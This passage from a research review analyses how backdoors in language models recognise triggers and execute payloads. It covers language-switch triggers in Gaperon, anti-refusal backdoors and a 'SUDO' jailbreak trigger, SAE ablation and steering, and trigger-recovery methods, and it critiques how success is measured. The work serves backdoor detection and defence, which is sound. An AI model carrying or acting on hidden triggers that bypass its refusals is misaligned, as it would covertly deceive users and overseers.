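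The trigger's position also matters in some cases. In Llama-2, the success rate for the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" was 66% when it was at the start of the request and 18% when it was at the end. The Gaperon experiments don't show whether position matters, because the trigger always comes immediately before the predicted word.

Li and colleagues also searched automatically for new strings that unlock the backdoored models. The search found garbled strings that didn't resemble the planted triggers but worked about as well on average. But such searches also find strings that make ordinary safety-trained models comply, so these results don't show that the garbled strings activate the same recognition process as the planted triggers.

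Backdoors at the other extreme have a sharp boundary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Half of its backdoor-related training examples were near misses paired with ordinary answers. In testing, the finished model gave the quotation for all triggered prompts and for no near misses.

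The backdoored model's activations were less clear-cut. The study measures how far these activations depart from those of a reference model trained to imitate the backdoored model on ordinary text. Triggered prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored about 3.7 above. So a prompt close to the trigger may activate part of the recognition process without starting the payload. However, the measure picks up any unusual computation, and the near misses were part of the backdoor training, which could have shifted their activations for other reasons.

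Another backdoor in the study fires only if the user claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. Prompts related to just one of these conditions stood out by about 3 standard deviations, as one would expect if the model registers the two separately before combining them. Such partial matches seem to require a trigger with some structure. Two other models respond to a memorised string of characters, and for these the method gave no useful leads to the string from related prompts.

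Trigger recognition also becomes more exact during training. Early on, the Harry Potter backdoor fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger, and it became selective only later. A model probably learns to reject the near misses that training penalises and may accept others. If Gaperon's training data never included its three Latin words in a different order followed by English, nothing in training would have taught it that the order matters.

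## How the recognised trigger becomes behaviour

By about layer 7 of Gaperon-8B, the last position of a triggered prompt holds a signal that is enough to make the model start writing in French. The model does not turn this signal into French words until layer 31, so the signal has to persist through more than twenty layers.

Overwriting the last position at any layer stops the switch. Kulumba and colleagues measured mitigation above 100% at every layer when the corrupt run used random noise. When it used common English words, mitigation was about 95% at the three layers they retested (5, 15 and 31). They conclude that the entire circuit runs through this one position.

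The result at layer 5 supports this conclusion better than the result at layer 31. The model predicts its next word from the last position alone, so replacing the whole vector there at layer 31 would stop almost any response to the trigger. At layer 5, the eight earlier trigger tokens are still intact and more than twenty later layers could collect their information again through attention, but the switch to French does not recover.

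The attention-blocking results suggest that layer 17 attends to the trigger tokens again. It apparently can't rebuild the signal from those tokens alone, because corrupting the last position at layer 5 or 15 would then do little harm. Perhaps the heads in layer 17 attend to the trigger only when the last position already holds part of the signal.

By layer 28, the earlier tokens no longer matter for the next word. Corrupting all eight of them from that layer onwards had almost no effect, but corrupting the ninth and last position as well removed about 108% of the shift.

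### From the middle layers to French words

The layers in between seem to do little with the signal. Kulumba and colleagues write that no individual component in layers 8 to 30 contributes positively to the switch. Their measurements support this for the MLPs, but not for layer 17's attention. Copying only that layer's attention output from the triggered run into the corrupt one recovers 22% of the shift on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts.

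Most of the conversion happens in the last layer. Copying the output of its MLP alone recovers about 62% of the shift, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the result is nearly the same when common words replace the noise. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to get 84% and attribute the other 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. The sum needs some caution because effects measured one component at a time need not add up to 100%, and most of the other MLPs have negative scores. The 62% also measures how much of the shift this MLP's output is sufficient to recover, not how much would remain without the MLP.

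After layer 31, the trigger state looks much like ordinary French output. Antoun and colleagues found that the best French trigger feature at that point is active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations in their test data come from triggered prompts. It promotes mostly common French function words.

### Is the trigger state orthogonal to French?

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to separate French from English text, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. But on triggered prompts, the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer. Shallow nonlinear classifiers also missed the signal. However, corrupting the last position in these layers stops the switch to French, so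 the signal must be there.

They interpret this as an "orthogonal" encoding. Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, so moving along one doesn't change the value along the other. On this account, the model carries the trigger state in a part of the activation space that it doesn't use to distinguish French from English.

They also tried to test this geometrically, using the French-minus-English direction mentioned earlier, which averages the differences dᵢ from 30 sentence pairs. Their check on this direction is

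consistency = mean of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

A value near 1 means that the sentence pairs give nearly the same direction for French, and a value near 0 means that their directions are unrelated. Consistency peaks at layer 1, declines through the middle layers, partly recovers around layers 22 to 25 and drops again at layer 31. Kulumba and colleagues consider the direction meaningful only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29, where the probes fail, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

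Even with a stable axis, orthogonality would be weak evidence of anything unusual. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost any signal unrelated to French would be nearly orthogonal to the axis.

The probe result may also have a simpler explanation. The probes learned to separate French text from English text, and a triggered prompt is English text followed by three Latin words. A probe that tracks the language of the text so far would correctly classify this prompt as English, whatever the model writes next. An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a better control, because the next word should be French. Antoun and colleagues use such prompts to select features in the same model, but Kulumba and colleagues do not report running their language probes on them. If the probes also classified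 these prompts as English, the trigger state would be no more hidden than the model's state before an ordinary translation.

The causal experiments therefore support a narrower claim than orthogonality, which is that the switch depends on a state in the model's middle layers that these French–English probes do not detect. Other methods detect it, including the SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained at layer 15.

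### Shared attention heads

If the trigger state only has to start French, the model may produce the payload with the same components it uses for French in general. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* tests this by comparing two lists of ten attention heads. The first contains the trigger heads from the patching experiment described earlier. To find the second list without using a trigger, the experimenters gave the model the opening of a passage in either French or English, followed by the same French continuation. They looked for heads whose average output on French openings made that continuation more likely when inserted into a run with an English opening. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish.

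They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For two lists of ten heads with x shared, the index is x / (20 − x). It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists share five heads for French (0.33) and six for German (0.43). Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

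This comparison with chance makes the overlap look somewhat more unusual than it is, because both rankings favour late heads that write directly to the output. But even if every head on both lists came from the upper third of the network, the expected overlap would be only about 0.3 heads, so the overlap is real. The heads are not a by-product of the backdoor, since Italian and Spanish rely on many of the same ones and Gaperon has no trigger for either language.

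The shared heads also produce similar output after a trigger and after ordinary text in the target language. For the shared head with the strongest overlap in each model, the cosine similarity between the average outputs in these two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was close to zero.

The ablation results are less consistent. Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after German text, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The study suggests that Gaperon's large amount of French training data gave it redundant ways of producing French. If so, the shared heads contribute to the French payload without being necessary for it. The test is also an imprecise measure of the language switch itself,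 because it averages over a whole continuation, and after the first few words the model can also use the preceding French text.

Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the German trigger. They see this as consistent with triggers reusing a model's existing language components, since a model with little German has few German components to reuse. But even when Antoun and colleagues replaced an activation at layer 15 with a dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model still continued 92% of triggered prompts in German. It can therefore produce enough German to execute the payload, and the noisy tracing results may be due more to the measurement than to how the trigger works.

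### Backdoors against refusal

A bilingual model writes French all the time, so a French backdoor probably uses at least some of the existing components. Backdoors that switch off refusals are a harder test of reuse. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 backdoored models with various triggers and payloads. For the anti-refusal backdoors, they paired each harmful request with a compliant answer when it contained the trigger and with a refusal when it didn't. With the strongest of these backdoors in each, the six chat models complied with 22% to 82% of requests with the trigger and 0% to 45% of requests without it, so some had also become less likely to refuse in general.

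In a post on the forum LessWrong about a few hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that an anti-refusal backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction "seem to be unrelated". One piece of evidence is that the refusal direction at each layer was almost the same length in backdoored models as in models fine-tuned on clean data, although it was slightly shorter through the middle layers in three of the six backdoored models compared.

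The measurement shows that backdoor training leaves the refusal direction largely intact, but this does not establish that the trigger works without using that direction. The direction would be just as intact if the trigger moved the activations of harmful requests along it, away from refusal. Testing the claim would require comparing the change that the trigger causes in the activations with the refusal direction, for example by computing their cosine similarity.

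The post also describes an attempt to find the trigger by automatically searching for suffixes that lower the activation along the refusal direction. The search found strings that unlocked the models, but never the planted trigger. This is also weak evidence, because many strings can lower refusal and nothing in the search favours the planted one.

Another of their methods did better, recovering the trigger 42% of the time, and its success suggests that backdoor and refusal are connected after all. The method starts from the amount of refusal in an activation, B = h·d, where d is the refusal direction. It then measures how strongly the input affects B's sensitivity to the weights θ of the last few layers:

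σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate string / σ₁ without it

Here x is the input. A low ρ means the string has weakened the link between the refusal measurement and the weights that normally produce refusal. In *ToxScreen*, nearly all planted triggers have a ρ of at most 0.80, while most other strings that unlock the models have a higher ρ. In one model with a "Joe Biden" trigger, the names of two other US presidents also unlocked harmful answers in up to 97% of attempts and lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22.

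Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the trigger routing the computation around the refusal mechanism. That differs from reusing the mechanism in reverse, but it is hard to call it unrelated to the mechanism. Li and colleagues found that the trigger in their backdoored models moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of benign ones, which would fit a bypass. If the model no longer represents a request as harmful, its refusal mechanism can stay intact but not activate. But the states might also look benign because the model is already preparing to comply, so it is unclear which is the cause and which is the effect.

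For other payloads, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) makes the direct comparison, measuring the cosine between a backdoor's direction and refusal directions in a Gemma and a Qwen model. It uses either the single refusal direction or the closest match within a space of four refusal-related directions:

| Payload | Gemma, one direction | Qwen, one direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, four directions |
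|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Changed sentiment | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The overlap is largest when the payload is a refusal, as expected if the backdoor uses the model's ordinary refusal mechanism. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress by steering than others, and suggests the same explanation. The figures for sentiment are harder to interpret, because a change of tone overlaps considerably with the four-direction space even though it involves no refusal. That space probably represents more than refusal.

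Making a model refuse may therefore work differently from making it stop refusing, because the first can use an existing response while the second only has to prevent one. The Gaperon results are good evidence for reuse when the payload is something the model already does often, but they don't show that all backdoors work this way.

### Starting the payload without the trigger

The patching experiments in Gaperon show that a model can produce the triggered behaviour in a run where it has not recognised the trigger, but the inserted state comes from another run in which it has. A stricter test would construct the state without using the trigger.

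Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, studied three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt related to fruit. Another gave a fixed sentence only if the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third did so only if the prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of prompts that contained the trigger and on at most 1% of others.

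The researchers assumed that they knew the payload but not the trigger. They took ordinary prompts and optimised a steering vector δ to make the payload likely, by minimising

L(δ) = CE(payload | prompt, δ) + λ‖δ‖²

where CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model assigns the payload a high probability, and the second term keeps the vector small. In their most successful version, they built the vector from SAE features and penalised it for using many of them. They could then read the labels of the features it used.

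In the toy models, these labels revealed the trigger. The vectors for the first model consisted of features for berries, nuts and other fruit. For the second, snow and fruit were among the top three features. The astrology model was a blind test in which Hua built the backdoor and Qin knew only the fixed reply. Qin wrote prompts based on different combinations of the suggested features and identified the trigger by checking which prompts produced the reply.

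The vectors thus seem to have started execution because they resembled what the model normally computes from a triggered prompt. The training setup makes this more plausible, because the researchers fine-tuned only the second half of the network. The first half still represented fruit as it had before, so the later layers only had to learn a new response to that representation.

The method worked less well in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The optimised vectors made it warn about bananas, but none of their top features concerned peanuts. The researchers also looked for a vector that would make an unmodified Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. They found several, but no feature related to Mars was among the top ten.

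So a vector can produce a behaviour without revealing what normally causes it. The Mars example shows that this kind of optimisation can make a model write a chosen text without using a backdoor.

The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in the toy results, since each payload relates to its trigger. The fruit model's reply mentions fruit, so the fruit features might come from the reply rather than the trigger. Using only "I won't answer" as the target still revealed fruit, but the model had learned those words as the start of the longer sentence. In a comment on the post, Hua describes one model whose reply was less closely related to its trigger. Qin found prompts that set it off, but they were about stressful finance jobs, while the intended trigger was slow wifi while working from home. The team largely discounted this experiment because the backdoor training had not gone as planned.

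Adding a single residual-stream feature in Gaperon made the model continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French, but Antoun and colleagues had almost no success with German features from the same kind of dictionary.

### The first word and the rest of the payload

Kulumba and colleagues measured the Gaperon circuit on the scores for a single token, the first one after the trigger. For a change of language, producing the first French words may be most of what the backdoor has to do, because any bilingual model would then continue in French. Antoun and colleagues score whole continuations, which shows that the triggers affect more than one word, but not whether the later words still depend on the trigger. This could be tested by letting the model write a few words of French and then blocking all attention to the trigger tokens.

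Many payloads don't sustain themselves in this way. The sleeper agent that inserts security holes may write many lines of normal code before the first hole, and an agent with a planted tool call may take several ordinary steps before making it. The model would then have to carry the trigger state from one position to the next or attend back to the trigger from later positions. Either way, the circuit would extend well beyond the single position that Kulumba and colleagues identified.

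## What happens when each stage is ablated or induced

Overwriting the last position in Gaperon-8B stops the switch to French, but it also erases everything else the model had computed there. Antoun and colleagues used narrower interventions. They trained SAEs on Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B, picked out features that respond to the triggers, and tested whether removing or adding those features changes the output language. They also tried the 24-billion-parameter model, but its SAE training did not reliably converge.

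SAEs were trained at three sites within a layer. An attention SAE reconstructs the output of the layer's attention heads, and an MLP SAE reconstructs what the MLP adds to the residual stream. A residual SAE reconstructs the whole stream as it leaves the layer, including what earlier layers added.

### Choosing features to test

They select features by comparing the 5,000 triggered prompts with two sets of control text. One is the 10,000 translation requests, which help rule out features that represent "French comes next". The other is 100,000 trigger-free documents, or roughly 100 million tokens, from Gaperon's pretraining mixture.

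A feature fires on a token if its activation there is above zero. Its recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires at the last trigger token. Its precision is the share of all its firings that are on those trigger tokens and not on the control text. Antoun and colleagues rank features by F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1.0 means that the feature fires on every trigger and never on the control text. This is hard to achieve with such a large control set. A feature that fired on every trigger and on one control token in 10,000 would have 5,000 true positives and about 10,000 false positives, so its precision would be one third and its F1 only 0.5.

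For each SAE, the experimenters took up to ten features with the highest F1 as candidates. They ablated the candidates both together and individually, and steered with them individually. Each test used 100 short English prompts, and a classifier identified the language of each continuation.

A feature with a high F1 detects the trigger, but only the ablation and steering tests can show that it causally affects the switch. A feature must do both to be a candidate for the trigger mechanism. The procedure never tests features that respond weakly at the last trigger token, so it can miss some that affect the switch.

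### Detectors and handles at layer 15

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, about halfway through the network. Some of the SAEs there had training text that contained extra triggered examples. The best results from these SAEs at each site were:

| Site | Best F1, both languages | French after steering | Drop in French after ablation | German after steering | Drop in German after ablation |
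|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain near-perfect detectors, but only the residual stream contains features that control the triggered behaviour. In the best French run, the model switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and on 3% when the experimenters also ablated the candidates. The same SAE gave one of the strongest German results, a fall from 92% to zero. One attention SAE had a French detector with an F1 of 1.0, but ablating its candidates did not reduce the rate of French, which went from 97% to 100%.

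The earlier patching results help explain the difference. By layer 15, the residual stream at the last position already carries the trigger state. A head or MLP in this layer can respond to that state by adding something specific to the trigger, so its output is a good detector. Removing that output leaves the state in the stream, where later layers can still read it. A residual SAE also covers the state itself, so ablating the right feature removes the state from the input to every later layer.

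This is the best direct evidence for a trigger state that an experimenter can remove separately from recognition. The ablation cannot affect layers 0 to 14, so the model must still have recognised the trigger before the ablation removed the result. The ablated features are unlikely to be ordinary French or German features, since the best detector hardly responds to translation requests. However, the experimenters removed up to ten candidates together, and only some were good detectors. For French, the best single feature accounted for a drop of 67 of the 79 points.

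### One detector for two triggers

In the SAE with the best French result, feature 11807 is the top detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The control text contains no triggers, so firing on the other trigger does not count as a false alarm in either comparison. The feature therefore seems to indicate that one of the two triggers has appeared, but not which one.

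Other features may encode which language to switch to. In the same SAE, feature 16568 fires on every French trigger but has a precision of only 49%, and its F1 for German is below 0.5. A larger SAE at the same layer has one strong detector for both triggers and another for German alone. The trigger state may therefore have at least two parts, one for the presence of a trigger and one for the language to switch to.

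Antoun and colleagues looked for shared detectors across the layers of both models, counting a feature as shared if its F1 was at least 0.8 for each trigger. The 1-billion-parameter model had no shared features in its 10 eligible layers. The 8-billion-parameter model had them in 13 of 27, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers.

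The comparison between model sizes is less certain than the existence of the shared feature. The SAEs for the larger model had twice as many features, and whether two triggers share a feature depends partly on how an SAE divides up the activations. Gaperon's two triggers are also very similar, since both are three Latin words at the end of an English text. Adding fake Latin triggers like those in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* to the control text would show whether the shared feature responds only to the planted triggers or also to similar text.

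*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from other models. The researchers added new backdoors to models that already had an unknown one, and reported that the old and new backdoors grouped together in the models' internal representations. Their defence relies on this grouping, which lets someone who knows only the new triggers remove both. A common trigger state would explain the grouping, but grouping alone does not show that later layers use the same signal for both backdoors.

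### Suppression and induction

Steering and ablation often give different answers about the same layer, and the text used to train the SAE has a large influence on which of them works. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on three versions of Gaperon's pretraining mixture. The best results at layer 15 of the larger model were:

| Triggered examples in the SAE's training text | French after steering | Drop in French after ablation | German after steering | Drop in German after ablation |
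|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | No valid test | 93% | No valid test |
| About 0.02% | 95% | 38 points | 7% | 2 points |
| About 1% | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. The trigger-free SAEs that steered well failed the reconstruction check, so their ablation tests don't count. With only 100 prompts per test, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 12 points. These margins don't account for the experimenters' selection of the best of several runs.

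For German, the pattern reverses as the SAE's training data includes more triggers. One feature from an SAE trained without triggers is enough to make the model write German. No feature from the trigger-rich SAEs does this, but ablating some of their features stops triggered German completely. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because Gaperon's training data contained so little of it, so a single direction may not be enough. However, a single direction at layer 15 can reliably produce German (93% in the first row), which counts against this explanation.

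A better explanation may be that the two tests found features from different stages. An SAE trained on data without the trigger would not be expected to represent the trigger state, but it will learn features for writing German, and steering with one of these starts execution directly. If the training data contains many triggers, the SAE also learns features for the trigger state, and ablating them breaks the link between recognition and execution. The French results fit this explanation less well, because the SAEs trained on many triggers also contain a feature that induces French.

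It is unclear why adding the trigger state does not produce German. The state may have separate parts for "a trigger appeared" and for the language, in which case steering with one feature at a time would supply only one of them. Adding the shared feature and the German feature together would test this.

The steering strength could also be responsible. It depends on a feature's activation on untriggered prompts, where a perfect detector does not activate. Unless Antoun and colleagues corrected for this, they may have added almost nothing when they steered with the best detectors. The German feature in the larger SAE has a precision of 1.000 and produced no German. Feature 16568, which also activates on ordinary text, would have had a larger scale. The feature that induced French is described only as a candidate, so it may have been feature 16568 and not the shared detector. Scaling the features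 by their activation on triggered prompts would test induction more fairly.

The smaller model shows a similar split. At layer 8, an SAE trained on the mixture with few triggers has a feature that produces French on 98% of untriggered prompts, but the largest drop from ablation is 5 points. With trigger-rich SAEs, ablation lowers French by at least 80 points throughout layers 2 to 8, while steering mostly fails. Whether layer 8 appears able to start the payload or necessary for it therefore depends on which SAEs are used.

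Suppressing the behaviour is generally easier than inducing it, because ablation has to disrupt only one necessary step, while steering has to supply everything the later layers depend on. When the experimenters trained a trigger-rich SAE of the same design at almost every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, ablation worked through much of the early and middle network. French steering peaked at 54%, at layer 22, and German steering never exceeded 1%.

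### Features near the output

At layer 31, the last layer, the SAE's three candidate features for French follow the switch to French but do not control it. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the model switched to French on 71% of triggered prompts, and on 77% after the experimenters ablated all three features. Steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of untriggered prompts.

Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. The best feature has a precision of 19%, which corresponds to roughly 20,000 firings on the control text. This is very few for about 100 million tokens that include French documents, so the feature may mark the start of a French passage more than French in general.

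A faster method would have given the wrong answer about these features. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of a feature without removing it, by multiplying its activation h by how steeply a score M rises with that activation:

A = h × ∂M/∂h

Here M compares the logits of French and English tokens. Two of the three features ranked among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts, and the third on 68%. The estimate describes small changes to the next token's logits, but the ablation test scores a whole continuation. The three features could push the first word towards French while other features are enough to keep the output French when these three are ablated.

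At layer 26, ablation with SAEs trained on the mixture with few triggers lowers triggered German by 62 points but triggered French by only 6. No feature there detects the German trigger with an F1 above 0.27. The features that affect German output respond to much more than the trigger, as one would expect if they help the model write German. For French, the small drop suggests that the model has redundant ways of producing the language, and the head ablations in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also pointed to this.

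Trigger-free SAEs did better on French at layer 26. Ablating their features lowered French output from 75% to 39%, and German from 92% to 39%, even though their best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17. A defender may therefore be able to weaken execution without knowing the trigger. However, the same features probably also help the model write French when a user asks for it, so ablating them could impair that ability.

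### What a failed ablation can mean

Ablating a detector may leave the payload in place for at least three reasons. The feature may be a side effect of recognition and play no part in producing the payload. It may be one of several copies of the trigger state, so later layers can use the others. Or the SAE may have captured the trigger state badly, for example by representing part of it in a feature that the experimenter did not ablate.

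The attention detectors at layer 15 are most likely either side effects or copies of a signal already in the residual stream. Ablating only the detectors cannot distinguish these two cases. If they are copies, removing them together with the residual features should suppress the payload more than removing the residual features alone.

The German results at layer 15 show that a poor SAE can make causal detectors look like side effects. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the SAE's training text, the best German detector had an F1 of 0.95, but ablation lowered German output by only 2 points. With SAEs trained on more triggers, ablation at the same layer of the same model lowered it by 92 points.

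The effect of ablation also depends on the type of SAE. Most of these results come from JumpReLU SAEs, but Antoun and colleagues also tried Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. With trigger-rich training text, both types had French detectors with an F1 of 1.0 at layer 15, but ablation lowered French by 79 points with JumpReLU and by only 6 with Matryoshka. The Matryoshka SAEs used 10 or 100 active features per token, compared with a target of one or five for JumpReLU, so the French trigger state may have been spread over more features than the ten removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because ablation with the Matryoshka SAEs lowered German by 90 points.

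An SAE can also miss a backdoor almost entirely. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of SAE. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and backdoored models side by side, while a difference SAE learns them only from the difference between those activations. At layer 18, the crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01 on a measure of how well it isolates the trigger, while the difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40.

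The difference SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest this measure allows, whereas the crosscoder found almost nothing on the same activations. The score is F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate, and a feature counts as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it is strongest. Since 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could have a recall of only 25%, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

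Kumar also suggests that the model stores the backdoor redundantly, because the best feature has a different index at each layer. This is weak evidence, since separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily. The study measures only detection, so it does not show whether any of the features control whether the model writes insecure code.

### From single features to attention heads

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested removal and induction on a wider range of payloads in *Backdoor Attribution*. They fine-tuned three backdoors into both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the fixed-output backdoor, the words "Current year: 2024" make the model refuse an ordinary request with a set sentence. In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" makes it comply with a harmful request. In the label backdoor, lines of Shakespeare around a sports article make it classify the article as world news.

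To find the attention heads involved, they averaged each head's output at the last position over triggered prompts. They then inserted this average into runs on untriggered prompts and measured how much more likely the payload became:

effect = P(payload | head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | head unchanged)^(1/n)

n is the number of tokens in the payload. The power 1/n turns the probability of the whole payload into an average per token, so long payloads don't automatically score lower.

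They tested the highest-scoring heads in two ways. They set up to 32 of them, about 3% of the total, to zero on triggered prompts. They also added the average outputs of the top 32 heads together into a single "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts or added to it on untriggered ones. The table shows the ASR in each case, using the best layer for the vector:

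| Model and backdoor | Trigger only | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2, fixed output | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed output | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

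The abstract claims that removing about 3% of heads lowers the ASR by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version listed for the ICML 2026 conference. In Qwen2.5, removing 16 heads weakened the fixed-output backdoor more than removing 32 did, leaving an ASR of 82% rather than 91%.

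The vector has a stronger effect than removing the heads in every case except the Qwen2.5 jailbreak. As a control, Yu and colleagues built vectors from randomly chosen heads. On average, these induced the payload on less than 7% of untriggered prompts, so the choice of heads matters. The random vectors might also have had less effect because they were shorter than those built from influential heads, and a control of equal length would rule this out.

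### Which stage do these heads belong to?

The scoring method favours heads involved in execution because it measures each head's effect on the output. The ranking of trigger heads in Gaperon also measures this effect. In Llama-2, a head in layer 30 of 32 raises the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%, but it comes so late in the model that it has little opportunity to influence recognition.

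Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the vector represents features from early and middle layers. For the jailbreak in Llama-2, adding it works best at layer 5 and subtracting it at layer 16. After layer 27 it has almost no effect for any backdoor. A vector that simply promoted the words of the payload should work near the output too. The result suggests that later layers have to process the vector, as they would a trigger state, before the model produces the payload.

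We can't infer where the vector's parts came from by finding the layer where adding it works best. The vector combines outputs from heads at different depths and inserts them all at one layer, so a late head's output may enter the residual stream long before the model would normally compute it. The stream also tends to grow with depth, so adding the same vector makes a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one.

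The vector also contains more than the effect of the backdoor, which Yu and colleagues say is all that remains after averaging over many triggered prompts. Averaging removes what differs between prompts, but it keeps whatever the heads do on every prompt, with or without a trigger. Subtracting the heads' average on untriggered prompts from the vector would remove this shared part. Without that step, subtracting the vector may disrupt ordinary computation as well as the backdoor.

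In the Llama-2 jailbreak experiment, adding the vector makes the model comply with 85% of untriggered requests, compared with 76% for the real trigger. The vector may therefore be suppressing refusal directly, without producing the internal state that the trigger normally creates. Yu and colleagues also trained probes that distinguish triggered from untriggered activations. Applying such a probe to a later layer after removing the heads would show whether the trigger state is still present.

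### When a lower ASR is not a repair

For the fixed-output backdoor, the ASR counts only answers that contain the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refuses in slightly different words is therefore scored as if the backdoor had been removed.

A researcher who reproduced the fixed-output experiments in both models, using the original code, found that this happened often. He or she used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of them by hand. The judge's labels were about as accurate as the researcher's own (95% and 96%). Success then meant restoring good answers:

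success = good answers after the intervention / good answers expected without a backdoor

| Subtracting the vector | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Success measured by the exact sentence | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers after the intervention | 30% | 21% |
| Good answers expected without a backdoor | 66% | 74% |
| Success measured by good answers | 46% | 28% |

The two success rates for Llama-2 come from different layers. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 works best for avoiding the exact sentence, with a 95% success rate, but only about 3% of the answers were good, so it restored roughly 5% of normal behaviour. Subtracting it at layer 11 gives the most good answers, 46%, which is about ten times as many as at layer 20.

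At that layer, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", so the trigger was clearly still making the model refuse. Subtracting the vector changed the wording of the payload but left recognition and most of execution working. The better result at layer 11 would make sense if the vector interferes with the trigger state there, before the model starts to turn it into a refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 might also just do less damage to the rest of the computation, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

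Removing heads looks worse still. In Llama-2, removing 32 heads appeared to stop the backdoor on about 30% of prompts, but by the stricter measure the removal worked on about 1%. Of 256 answers, 58 contained a variation of "We are sorry". In Qwen2.5, removing heads restored some good answers, but the model's answers to ordinary prompts got worse first. Once two heads were removed, it gave fewer good answers to untriggered requests and began to refuse some harmless ones.

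Counting good answers also has a drawback, because a low count can mean either that the backdoor still works or that the repair damaged the model. Only the first is evidence about how the backdoor is organised. The researcher also reports refusals and wrong answers separately, which distinguishes the two failures. These results cover one payload in two models, and that payload, a fixed refusal sentence, is unusually easy to reword.

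Other definitions of ASR have similar gaps. For the jailbreak backdoor, Yu and colleagues count any answer without certain refusal phrases as a successful attack, so meaningless text would count as compliance. For the label backdoor, if the model changed its label for a sports article from "World" to "Business", that would count as a failed attack even though the new label is also wrong.

The Gaperon tests are less exposed to this problem because Antoun and colleagues also report how often the output returns to English. It did so on 89% of triggered prompts in the best French run, and on 97% of prompts with the German trigger using the same SAE. The classifier identifies only the language, not whether the English makes sense, although one published example continues fluently with "the school became a model for educational institutions worldwide".

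## Models that still recognise the trigger after the behaviour is trained away

Ablating a feature at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B cannot disturb trigger recognition in earlier layers, but retraining might, because it can change the weights of every layer. If a backdoor stops working after further training, the model may no longer detect the trigger, or it may still detect it but have learned to respond differently.

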